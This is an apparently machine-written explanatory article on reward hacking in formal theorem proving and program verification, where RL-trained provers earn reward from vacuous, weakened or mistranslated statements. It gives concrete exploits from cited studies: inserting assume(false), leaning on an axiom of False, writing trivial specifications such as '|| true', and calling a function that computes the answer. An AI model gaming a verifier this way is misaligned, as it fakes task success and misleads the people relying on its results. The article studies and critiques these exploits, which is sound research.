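# How theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning exploit wrongly formalized statements

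## What a proof checker certifies and how provers are trained on its verdict

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean is among the most widely used, and its library, Mathlib, is the largest collection of formal mathematics. In recent years researchers have trained language models, called provers, to write Lean proofs. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and an update makes the accepted kind of proof more likely. Lean's verdict is an attractive reward because it seems impossible to fake. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes formal theorem proving as a domain with "a perfect verifier".

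Before a prover can start, a person or another model has to translate the informal problem into Lean. In large training sets, a model usually does this translation, called autoformalization. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so if the translation is wrong, the prover can earn reward for a correct proof that has little to do with the original problem.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

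Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem anything (p q : Prop) (h : p) (h' : ¬p) : q := by
  contradiction
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two arbitrary propositions p and q, assumes that p holds (hypothesis `h`) and that p does not hold (hypothesis `h'`), and concludes q. The proof after `:=` is a single tactic. The Lean documentation chapter *Tactics* describes tactics as instructions for building a proof. They produce a proof term, which is an expression in Lean's core logic. Here, the term `absurd h h'` would work. The theorem shows that anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, which will matter later.

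The kernel is the small core of Lean that only checks proof terms. Every tactic has to produce a term for the kernel, so a bug in a tactic can make a good proof fail but should not make a bad one pass. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", which says that one can believe a proof by relying on the checker and ignoring the search that produced it. This suits language models well because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

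According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means only that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. One command lists the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any use of `sorry`, the placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. A stricter tool, comparator, builds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in a separate, trusted file. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, so these precautions apply to provers in particular. Even after the strictest check, one of the remaining assumptions it lists is that nobody made an error in the trusted statement.

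### How a formal statement goes wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of its collection of research problems in Lean, defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. It sorts these errors by whether the translator mistranslated a clear text, the text left something implicit, or the text did not say what its author meant. For a prover, the origin of the error matters much less than its effect on the proof.

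A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other, so a prover can prove it by deriving the contradiction and ignoring the conclusion. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, describes a case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formalization was meant to say that N is the smallest period of an object W, so it assumed that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N and trivially counts as a period in the formalization, so no N and W could satisfy the hypotheses, and the theorem was provable in a few steps.

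A weakened statement requires less than the original problem. The same audit found a problem that required both an inequality and its cases of equality, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. This makes the proof easier, though it may still be hard if most of the difficulty is in the part that remains.

A false statement has no proof for even the best prover to find. Small mistakes in formalization can make a statement unprovable. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of one benchmark, traces unprovable statements to missing brackets and to a wrong function from Mathlib.

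A missing condition can make a formal statement harder or easier to prove. Dropping an assumption from a theorem makes the theorem claim more, so it becomes harder to prove or false. But if the missing condition applies to something the prover must construct, the statement claims less. For example, if "positive" is left out of "find a *positive* n such that...", n = 0 may be enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class missing hypotheses with the errors that leave a statement weaker and easier, but this seems right only for the second kind of omission.

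A formal statement can also be true but about something other than the original claim. Take the claim that 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + ... + 1/(n(n+1)) is less than 1 for every n. If the translator uses natural numbers throughout, Lean rounds every term down to 0, and the theorem amounts to 0 < 1. Proving it does nothing to prove the original. This mistranslation is much easier to prove than the original, but another could just as well be harder. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) note in *The Faithfulness Gap* that searching for counterexamples catches false statements but cannot distinguish a true-but-wrong statement from the intended one.

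It is surprisingly hard to say exactly what "faithful" means. One informal claim can have several faithful Lean versions, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a benchmark of 227 textbook statements, allows for, so comparison with a single reference version will not do. Mohammad and Sheikh start from all the formal versions of a problem that competent mathematicians would accept, each with some probability. A candidate $F$ is $\varepsilon$-faithful if, for a version $G$ drawn at random from these,

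$$P(F \leftrightarrow G \text{ is provable in Lean with Mathlib}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The definition requires implication in both directions because a statement that is too strong still implies the intended one, and the intended one implies any statement that is too weak. Taken literally, though, it accepts too much. If $F$ and $G$ both have proofs, then each trivially implies the other, so 0 < 1 is provably equivalent to every theorem in Mathlib. The method still works in practice because it gives Lean only 30 seconds to prove each implication. It therefore measures whether one statement follows *easily* from another, which is probably closer to sameness of meaning than provable equivalence is.

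### Lean's conventions

Many misformalizations come from notation that looks ordinary and means something slightly different. Arithmetic in Lean returns a value for every input, including inputs for which a textbook would call the expression undefined:

```
example : (7 : ℕ) / 2 = 3 := rfl   -- division rounds down
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl   -- subtraction stops at zero
example : (7 : ℕ) / 0 = 0 := rfl   -- division by zero gives zero
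```

All three are documented behaviour, and The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* has similar examples. They do not make the logic inconsistent. Wayne's *divide by zero* explains that giving 1/0 a value does not break everything, although it feels as if it should. But these conventions do change whether some familiar statements are true. For example, "(n − 1) + 1 = n" is false for the natural number 0, because 0 − 1 is 0. "No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is also false, because x = 0 does.

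Lean gives no warning in such cases. On the Lean community's forum, a beginner posting as rzeta0 (2024) asked why a calculation containing 4/3 had gone through for a natural number, and learned that 4/3 is 1 there and that this is a common trap. Models that translate statements into Lean can make the same mistake, and others like it. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so "for every positive integer n" needs an explicit condition that n > 0. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists such conventions in its instructions to a model that judges formalizations. One is that Lean gives the value 0 to the integral of any non-integrable function. The integral of (sin x)/x from 0 to infinity therefore comes out as 0 in Lean, because it converges only conditionally, while textbooks give it as π/2.

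Undeclared names are a different sort of hazard. Before the kernel checks anything, Lean has to turn the written text into its core logic, a stage that The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls elaboration. If a statement mentions a name that nobody has declared, the default at this stage is to add it as a new parameter where possible. Hence Paz (2023), in *Why does lean allow undeclared variables in hypotheses?*, could compile

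```
example (_ : n = m) : True := trivial
```

without ever having said what n and m are. Paz had run into the behaviour by writing a hypothesis about a set `s` one place before the declaration of `s`. Lean took the first `s` for a separate variable, and the hypothesis no longer constrained the set that the rest of the statement was about. A misspelling can do the same, as The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures* warns. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off (`set_option autoImplicit false`) for machine-translated statements. With it on, the file compiles, and the mistake comes to light only when someone tries a proof and finds the statement trivial or impossible.

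### A worked example

Consider an invented exercise: "Let x be an integer with 2 − x = 5. Prove that x² = 9." The solution is that x = −3, and (−3)² = 9. Suppose a model translates the exercise with ℕ, the natural numbers, where it should have written ℤ, the integers:

```
theorem square_of_x (x : ℕ) (h : 2 - x = 5) : x ^ 2 = 9 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The statement compiles and looks right at a glance, but the hypothesis `h` can never hold, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and 2 − x is therefore always 0, 1 or 2. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with the task of deriving a contradiction, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, finds one in `h`. The number −3 appears nowhere, and the same two lines still prove the theorem if the 9 is changed to a 10.

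### The training loop

He and colleagues set the problem up as follows. There is a dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{x_i\}$ of theorem statements and a prover $\pi(y \mid x)$, a model that gives each possible proof $y$ of $x$ some probability. The reward is

$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ proves } x\},$$

that is, 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Training takes a statement, samples several proofs from the current model, runs each through Lean, updates the model on the results and moves on to further statements. He and colleagues sample 32 proofs per statement. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) samples four, allows Lean 15 seconds for each and treats anything slower as a failure; it also gives small penalties for individual faulty tactics.

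Each $x$ in He and colleagues' dataset contains a natural-language description and a formal statement, but the reward depends only on the formal statement. Their claim that verification is "immune to spurious solutions" therefore holds only to the extent that the formal statement matches the description.

There are two main ways to update the model. In expert iteration, the model is trained to imitate the accepted proofs. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, credits Polu and Sutskever with bringing the method to formal theorem proving in 2020. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains a model to shorten proofs, samples four candidates for each proof, uses Lean to find the shortest correct one, fine-tunes on the successes, and repeats. *Compile to Compress* (2026) lets the prover revise its last failed attempt until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out,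 then trains on the successful sequences of repairs.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning optimizes the reward directly, raising the probability of proofs that scored well and lowering that of proofs that scored badly. He and colleagues use a variant that compares each proof's score with those of the others sampled for the same statement. Plain expert iteration discards failed proofs instead of training the model away from them. Both methods treat any accepted proof as a success, including the two-line proof of `square_of_x`.

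Every attempt to prove a false statement scores 0, so false statements use up computation and give the model nothing to imitate. He and colleagues therefore kept only about 10,000 of roughly 140,000 machine-translated statements, choosing ones that an earlier search had proved. This filter sensibly removes false statements, but it keeps vacuous and weakened ones, which are the easiest for a search to prove.

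The usual measure of a prover is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is accepted. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For $p$ = 1% this gives 1% at k = 1, about 27.5% at k = 32 and 99.4% at k = 512. So a trick that the model tries only once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly appear at least once in 512 attempts, and once is enough for the problem to count as solved.

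Papers on theorem provers often use three benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 high-school-level problems, and according to *Formal Conjectures* the best provers now solve more than 99% of them. ProofNet has 371 undergraduate problems, many of them textbook exercises. PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and recent provers are saturating it too.

### Statement exploits and pipeline exploits

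A prover has two ways to earn reward without solving the intended problem, and they need different fixes. The model doesn't have to intend either one, because the reward is the same however the proof was produced.

In a pipeline exploit, the checking software counts something as a proof although the intended statement remains unproved. Benchmark files often leave `sorry` where the proof should go, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this adds the statement to Lean's environment as if it were proved. If the setup lets a prover cite that entry, the prover can "prove" the theorem by citing the theorem itself. A stricter check that lists the axioms used would reveal the `sorry`.

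A statement exploit is a valid proof that succeeds because the formal statement is vacuous or weakened. The proof of `square_of_x` is an example. It uses no `sorry`, unusual axiom or bug, and `square_of_x` is a true theorem about natural numbers, but it is not the theorem in the exercise. Comparator would confirm that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file, but the mistake is in that file. Replacing ℕ with ℤ there fixes the statement, and the two-line proof then fails because `omega` finds no contradiction.

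## 2024: machine-translated statements become training data

A prover trained by reinforcement learning needs a new formal statement for each exercise, whereas a chess program can play itself millions of times from the same starting position. In early 2024 there were not many formal statements to practise on. miniF2F is small because every problem in it took an expert's time. Ying, Wu and colleagues noted in *Lean Workbook* (2024) that Mathlib, though large, mostly contains basic theory, with little at the level of contest problems. Problems in ordinary language are plentiful on the internet, so several groups used language models to translate them into Lean.

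Training on machine-translated statements led to large gains. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on half of miniF2F, with 128 attempts per problem. It solved 27.5% of the problems at the start, 31.2% after training on Mathlib proofs, and 42.6% after training on proofs of machine-translated statements. The translated set was about 13 times larger than the Mathlib set, so the bigger improvement could come from the amount of data, the kind of data, or both. Machine translation was attractive because it supplied more Lean than anyone could have written by hand.

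There were too many machine-translated statements to check by hand. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized only 430 graduate algebra problems and still found that comparing the Lean statements with the English originals was the most laborious part of the work.

In 2024 wrongly formalized statements did not seem to threaten the reward. In August Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, trained a prover by reinforcement learning on Lean's verdicts. They called this signal "accurate", which it is about proofs, and named one drawback, that success is rare on hard problems. Their statements came from a pool that included machine translations by DeepSeek and Lean Workbook. Researchers who worried about wrong statements at the time worried mostly about wasting computation on them.

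### DeepSeek-Prover's filters

In the first DeepSeek-Prover paper, from May 2024, Xin and colleagues took some care over the statements. They collected 869,659 problems from the web, mostly competition problems in algebra and number theory, and had their model translate them into Lean. Two filters left 712,073 formal statements, but they do not report how many each filter removed.

As one filter, the model described each Lean statement in English and rated it from "excellent" to "poor", and Xin and colleagues dropped everything rated "fair" or "poor". The criteria were relevance to current research, depth, links to other fields, the needs of the Lean community and innovativeness. None of these concerns whether the Lean matches the original problem. The filter was meant to remove statements that were too simple, so it probably caught some misformalizations that had become trivial, but a weakened,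 vacuous or false statement could easily look substantial enough to stay. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) later gave its grading model both the original problem and the Lean statement and told it to judge the translation.

The other filter, hypothesis rejection, targeted vacuous statements. Xin and colleagues replaced the conclusion with `False` and had the model try to prove it. If it succeeded, the hypotheses contradicted each other, so they discarded the statement. In their example, one hypothesis was that *every* complex number z satisfies z² = −1. Setting z = 1 gives a contradiction, and the model found a one-line proof.

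Every such rejection is certain, because Lean has checked it. But the filter catches only the contradictions that the current model can find in the attempts it gets. A stronger model, or the same model with more attempts, may later find others. Xin and colleagues repeated the whole process as the model improved, which should have helped.

Hypothesis rejection also misses contradictions outside the hypotheses. One of the proved translations in the paper's appendix states that, for f(x) = x³ − ax − 1, if every x with f(x) ≤ 0 lies outside the interval from −1 to 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 whatever a is, and 0 lies inside the interval, so the condition never holds and the statement would be true with any number in place of 3. The Lean version puts this condition inside the conclusion, as the "if" part of an implication. Its only hypothesis is the definition of f, which is consistent. The English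 problem has the same flaw, so a careful comparison of the two versions would not have caught it.

After both filters, at least 20% of the statements were still incorrect, which would be more than 140,000. "Incorrect" here seems to mean false, since the concern was time lost trying to prove statements that have no proof. Xin and colleagues therefore searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded. They also added the proofs of negations to the training data.

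This deals with many false statements but perhaps not all. As Xin and colleagues write it, the negated version keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. This matters for another of their examples, a statement that they offer as the corrected form of a vacuous one. It says that a certain determinant D satisfies D² = 154 for all nonzero real numbers a, b and c. The determinant works out as

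$$D = -a + 25b - 11c,$$

which is 13 when a = b = c = 1, and 13² is 169. So the correction is false. But the negated version, that D² is *never* 154 for nonzero a, b and c, is false as well, because other choices do give 154. If the software follows the paper's notation, neither search can ever succeed. The fix is to negate the whole statement, including the "for all", so that a single counterexample is enough.

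When hypothesis rejection misses a vacuous statement, both searches can succeed, and whichever finishes first supplies a training example. Letting both run to the end would have exposed some of these contradictions.

A weakened but true statement passes all of these checks. It can get a good grade, its hypotheses are consistent, and its negation has no proof. The appendix has a case of this too, about two functions f and F defined with binomial coefficients. The English, which is rather garbled, asserts that numbers with certain properties exist. Writing N for n(n − 1)/2, the Lean version says that for every n from 2 upwards

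$$\exists k\,\bigl(f(k) = N \rightarrow \exists m\,(F(m) = N \rightarrow m = k)\bigr).$$

Proving this only requires choosing any k and setting m equal to it, without using the binomial coefficients. Xin and colleagues describe this translation as "semantically faithful and effective". Their appendix discusses three proved translations, and only one, about dot products of vectors, is a sound exercise. Three examples are not a representative sample, but Xin and colleagues presumably picked ones they thought were good.

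### Back-translation in Lean Workbook

Ying and colleagues checked their Lean statements against the original English problems. They began with 327,870 problems from a contest forum, and their model produced Lean that compiled for 205,079 of them. The model then translated each Lean statement back into English, and a second model judged whether the result was the same problem as the original. Only 57,231 passed. The second model no doubt rejected some good translations, but if its judgments were even roughly right, most statements that compiled did not match the original problems.

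Ying and colleagues then checked about 95 of the surviving statements by hand, between five and ten per topic, and estimated an accuracy of 93.5% after weighting by topic. The remaining mistakes included writing an exponent of 1/3 as whole-number division, which gives 0, and translating "the maximum of a is 10" as a ≤ 10, which is weaker because it doesn't require that a can reach 10. After several rounds of correction, the model still translated each of these correctly only about half the time.

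Back-translation is a poor way to find the exponent mistake, because (abc)^(1/3) reads as a cube root in English whichever kind of division the Lean code uses. *Herald* (2024), which used back-translation to evaluate its own translation model, acknowledges that the method is not perfectly accurate but calls it one of the few practical options at scale. The Herald team also counted a problem as translated if any of 128 attempts passed, which gave wrong translations many chances to pass.

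Ying and colleagues' prover solved 4,898 of the 57,231 statements, with 1,024 attempts at each. They do not report checking whether the solved statements were faithful translations. The accuracy of the full set is a poor guide to the accuracy of the solved ones, because defects can make statements easier to prove. If only 2% of all the statements were trivial because of a defect, and the prover solved all of those, they would make up almost a quarter of the statements it solved.

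Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, later used more than 20,000 days of processor time trying to prove or disprove the statements in an enlarged version of the set. They proved 10,880 and disproved 3,195, so nearly a quarter of the statements they settled were false. Another 68,200 remained open. The share of false statements may not hold for the whole set, because a wrong translation may be quicker to refute than a correct one is to prove. They also found that many problems took almost no time, which suggested to them that the set contained many trivial ones. They did not examine how many were trivial because of a bad translation.

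### AlphaProof: prove or disprove

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its prover AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry system, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, gives the details. It reports that a version of Google's Gemini model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. (Wu and colleagues (2024) had put the number of statements at 100 million.) Gemini translated each problem in many different ways to raise the chance that at least one translation was right.

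Many of the other translated statements must have been wrong. When Lean experts judged the translator on 50 IMO problems, it got 60% right on a single try (81% in algebra, 33% in combinatorics). Many of the training problems were probably easier than IMO problems, but even a 10% error rate would mean 8 million unfaithful statements.

During training, a program called the matchmaker sends AlphaProof statements, each with a randomly chosen instruction to try to prove or disprove it. To disprove a statement, AlphaProof has to prove the negation of the whole statement, including any "for all", so one counterexample is enough. A vacuous statement is true, so AlphaProof can't disprove it.

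The reward is the same for both tasks. Each tactic costs 1 point, and where a proof splits into several parts, only the longest branch counts. If that branch has $T$ tactics, the total is

$$G = -T.$$

AlphaProof learns to imitate the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs and to predict how many steps remain. Hubert and colleagues discard failed attempts, so the training is closer to expert iteration than to a policy-gradient method. The scoring favours short proofs, and when a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, the shortest proof will often be to derive the contradiction.

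The matchmaker's choice of problems limits the damage somewhat. AlphaProof never gets a statement again after disproving it, and statements that it proves every time drop in priority, so statements with obvious defects take up little of the training. But the matchmaker gives high priority to statements that AlphaProof solves on only some attempts, and these can include vacuous statements with well-hidden contradictions. The DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 run had a similar bias. For its reinforcement learning, Xin and colleagues picked about 4,500 statements that the model could already prove with moderate success.

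### Wrong statements as exercises

Hubert and colleagues argue that a formal statement is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it. They add that wrong translations are often resolved quickly and are sometimes "interesting problems in their own right".

AlphaProof receives only the Lean statement, not the English original, so a mismatch between the two cannot give it conflicting inputs. A proof of a mistranslated statement still follows Lean's rules, and its tactics may be useful in other proofs.

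The results also support the argument up to a point, because AlphaProof learned a lot of real mathematics from the 80 million statements, whatever their faults. Hubert and colleagues tested it on problems that people had formalized, including a version of miniF2F from which they had removed errors such as false statements and contradictory hypotheses. With 12 hours of search per problem on one Google TPU chip, it solved 97.7% of the miniF2F test problems and 43.7% of a set of past IMO problems. Exploiting wrongly formalized statements cannot explain much of that success.

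For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on hundreds of thousands of altered versions of the target problem, some made by mechanically changing its hypotheses or conclusion. These versions are not meant to mean the same thing as the original, but training on them raised the score on the IMO set from 43.7% to 58.3%, with vastly more computation.

Practice on false statements also seems to have helped AlphaProof disprove wrong answers. Some IMO problems ask contestants to find an answer and then prove it. For each such problem in 2024, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

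None of this shows that faithful and unfaithful statements are equally useful. Testing that would require training one prover on each kind, and Hubert and colleagues report no such experiment. The closest experiment is in Xin and colleagues' first paper, where they trained the same model on equal amounts of proof data from high-graded and low-graded statements. It solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems after training on the high-graded data and 38.1% after training on the low-graded data, compared with 27.5% with no extra training. So training on low-graded statements helped less than training on high-graded ones, but still helped a lot. But the statements were graded on how interesting they were, so this is only weak evidence about faithfulness.

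The argument also holds better for some kinds of wrong statement than for others. A true statement that differs from the original is still a good exercise, and so is a false one if the prover gets credit for refuting it. A weakened statement is at worst too easy. Vacuous statements are more of a problem, because training on them teaches the prover to look for a contradiction in the hypotheses and ignore the conclusion. Finding contradictions is an ordinary part of many proofs, but it solves a whole problem mainly when the problem is misstated or the theorem is an impossibility result.

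This habit doesn't help a prover on a carefully corrected benchmark, but it raises the score on a benchmark that also contains vacuous statements. In 2025, Lean users found DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proving a miniF2F problem this way. The habit also inflates success rates on the training set. Hubert and colleagues describe the growing share of settled statements as "mastery over its training curriculum", but that share includes any vacuous statements that AlphaProof proved. The argument also covers only proving statements, so it is no reason to worry less about models that write them too.

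### Graph2Tac and the axiom of `False`

Few reports from 2024 describe provers succeeding on defective material. The DeepSeek-Prover, Lean Workbook and StepProver papers include no audit of the statements their provers solved, and DeepSeek-Prover's appendix presents its two defective examples as successes. The clearest report concerns a different proof assistant, Coq, and a prover trained without reinforcement learning.

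Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024), in *Graph2Tac*, trained a neural network on human-written Coq proofs and tested it on packages of mathematics that it had not seen. After the tests they discovered that three of the packages contained inconsistent axioms. The one that mattered most was in a package called tlc:

```
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

Any theorem follows from this axiom. Developers use such axioms for convenience while they work and do not intend them for finished proofs. The main version of Graph2Tac used this one to prove 192 of the 500 test theorems from tlc.

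The theorems were fine, so this was a pipeline exploit, and listing the axioms behind each proof would have revealed it. The axiom was there by accident, but chance does not explain how often the network used it. Another version of Graph2Tac, which represented unfamiliar definitions by random numbers, used it for only 25 theorems, which gives a rough idea of how often a search finds the axiom without information about what it is.

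A version given the names of definitions used the axiom for only 5 theorems, which suggests that the main version preferred it because it had no access to names. The main version represented each new definition by its structure alone, and Blaauwbroek and colleagues note that two definitions with the same structure get the same representation. The training data included a package, quickchick, with an axiom called `ignore_generator_proofs`, which also asserts `False`. If the network learned from human proofs that this axiom was useful, it would have treated `skip_axiom` as nearly the same thing, whereas names would have distinguished the two. Blaauwbroek and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

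They called it impressive that the network had discovered the axiom's importance, and left tlc out of their main comparison. A year later, co-author Jason Rute was more offhand about the case. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a Lean forum thread opened by Jiang (2025), he recalled it as "just an axiom of False" that they had not taken care to check for. In another thread, *ProverBench*, Rute (2025) recalled that DeepSeek had tested for false and vacuous statements in 2024, and was surprised that the company did not seem to have run those tests on its own new benchmark.

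## From late 2024: training runs in which the model also writes the statement

A prover like AlphaProof trains on existing statements, so it can exploit only the defects the translator left. From late 2024, several groups tried training loops in which the model also writes the formal statement, or trains alongside a partner that does. Such a model can create its own defects. If the reward depends only on accepted proofs, the model does best by writing the statement `True`, which has a one-step proof in Lean. These groups therefore also had to check the statements, and several reported what happened without this check.

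Much of the evidence comes from program verification, where the formal statement is a specification of what a program should do. Here is a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a condition on the output that Dafny has to prove for every input. A precondition, marked `requires`, would limit the inputs for which the postcondition must hold. This program returns the larger number, but its specification is weak because a program that returned |a| + |b| would also satisfy it. Adding `m == a || m == b` rules out any output other than the larger number. A specification can also be vacuous if no input meets its preconditions.

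### AlphaVerus

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) wanted a model to write verified programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Fewer than ten public repositories had Verus code to learn from, so they had the open model Llama 3.1 70B translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus. The model sampled 256 translations of each program, writing the specification, code and proof, and tried to repair the ones that failed. Translations that Verus accepted became examples in the prompts for the next round. The model's weights never changed, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but whatever Verus accepted could spread in later rounds.

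Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 programs without their filters. At first only one translation contained `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes the verifier assume a contradiction and so accept anything after it. That translation became an example for later rounds, and the model was soon putting the command in all its programs. Many programs passed verification, but the number of correct ones levelled off.

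This is a pipeline exploit, and a text search can block it. Once Aggarwal and colleagues had blocked it, the model found others. It wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in translated ones, and used a rare debugging option that allows infinite loops, so that a program could avoid returning a wrong answer by never finishing. Gaps in a specification are much harder to search for than a forbidden command.

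The full system has three filters. The first searches for `assume(false)` and similar commands, and for trivial preconditions. In the second, the language model compares the new specification with the Dafny original 32 times, and the system rejects the specification if enough verdicts are negative. The third, which Aggarwal and colleagues call the exploit model, is given the specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts any of its 32 attempts, the system discards the translation. The exploit model's prompt includes the example of a function that should compute powers of 2 but has the postcondition `result == result`.

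The exploit model works best on very loose specifications. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, an empty output satisfies it, so the exploit model should find the problem. If the output must also have the same length as the input and contain the same set of values, the specification is still too weak, because it allows [1, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 2]. But a program that satisfies it is about as hard to write as a real sorting program, so the exploit model will probably find nothing. The exploit model may also reject a good specification if the correct program is only one line long.

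With the filters on, the loop produced 247 accepted translations and 579 pairs, each made up of a specification and a trivial program that satisfies it. When the prompt included examples from the accepted translations, Llama's success rate on 85 functions from another benchmark rose from 11.8% to 27.1%, and to 32.9% with the repair search. People had written the specifications for these functions, so the model could not weaken them.

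Still, at least one wrong specification got through, and Aggarwal and colleagues print it as an example of a successful translation. The Dafny original defines a function by

$$R(0) = 0, \qquad R(n) = \begin{cases} R(n-1) - n & \text{if } R(n-1) > n, \\ R(n-1) + n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Its values begin 0, 1, 3, 6, 2. The Verus version instead requires the code to return n(n + 1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The code does so, and the proof is valid. The exploit model is used to find specifications that are too loose, whereas this one specifies the output exactly but describes the wrong function. The comparison with the original should have caught the error and did not.

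### Specifications for Dafny programs

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write specifications. The model received a Dafny program without annotations and returned it with preconditions, postconditions and any other annotations the proof needed. In the simplest version, the reward depended on whether the result compiled and whether Dafny verified it.

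Because the code is given, a false postcondition gets no verification reward, but a weak one gets as much as a strong one. The models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny could not prove and to write trivial ones. One specification included the conditions that "abc" equals "abc" and that 500 is at most 5000. Another ended a condition with `|| true` ("or true"), which makes any condition hold.

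To measure strength, Yan and colleagues compared each generated specification (Gen) with a reference (Ref). They had Dafny try to prove two implications:

$$\text{Ref}_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow \text{Gen}_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \text{Ref}_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow (\text{Gen}_{\text{post}} \Rightarrow \text{Ref}_{\text{post}}).$$

The first means that the generated specification covers every input that the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, its promise is at least as strong. Yan and colleagues then added a reward for passing both tests. These are the results on 512 held-out programs for their smallest and largest models, with 0.5 and 14 billion parameters:

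| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | Reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | Strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | Strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

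For the small model, the reward for verification raised the verified share by 59 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by less than 3. Yan and colleagues say the share of strong specifications fell during this training, so it presumably rose first. The strength reward led to somewhat fewer verified programs but many more strong specifications. Some of the improvement carried over to 300 harder programs made by chaining functions together. The 14B model matched or beat the reference on 7.7% of these, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

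The references can also be weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and Yan and colleagues kept the ones that Dafny verified, a test that trivial specifications also pass. A model that matches a weak reference gets full credit.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the comparison may also be too lenient. The program looks for a princess, marked "p", in an n-by-n grid. The reference specification guarantees that the returned position is inside the grid and contains a "p". After training with the reward for verification alone, the model wrote a specification that guaranteed only that each coordinate lies between −1 and n − 1. With the strength reward, its specification guaranteed that the position contains a "p" if neither coordinate is −1, and that the grid has no princess if both are. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference. But it allows the answer (−1, 3), which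 the reference rules out, so it does not imply the reference by itself. They run the test inside the program, where Dafny can also use facts about the code. If Dafny can prove the reference's guarantee from the code alone, any generated guarantee will pass.

One alternative is to fix the specification in advance. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) did this in a run on Dafny versions of programming exercises. The model wrote only the code and proof, and it received no reward if it altered the specification. Its average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but it was exploiting weaknesses already in the specifications. In an exercise about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. In another about the area of a farm, the specification contained a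 function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan looked at logged outputs for only five problems, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from exploits. The reward also included partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. A new run on these peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks and Tan had changed the answer format, so this drop does not measure exploits alone.

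In a later run, Tan used a larger model, let it revise its answers after reading Dafny's error messages, and set a penalty of −0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier. The verified share on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The penalty only protects the text of the specification, so this result depends on how well the filter worked.

### Self-play between a conjecturer and a prover

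In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a model acts as both conjecturer and prover. It writes new formal statements, tries to prove them, and trains on the successes by expert iteration. The conjectures aren't translated from informal statements, so they cannot be unfaithful, but they can still be vacuous or pointless.

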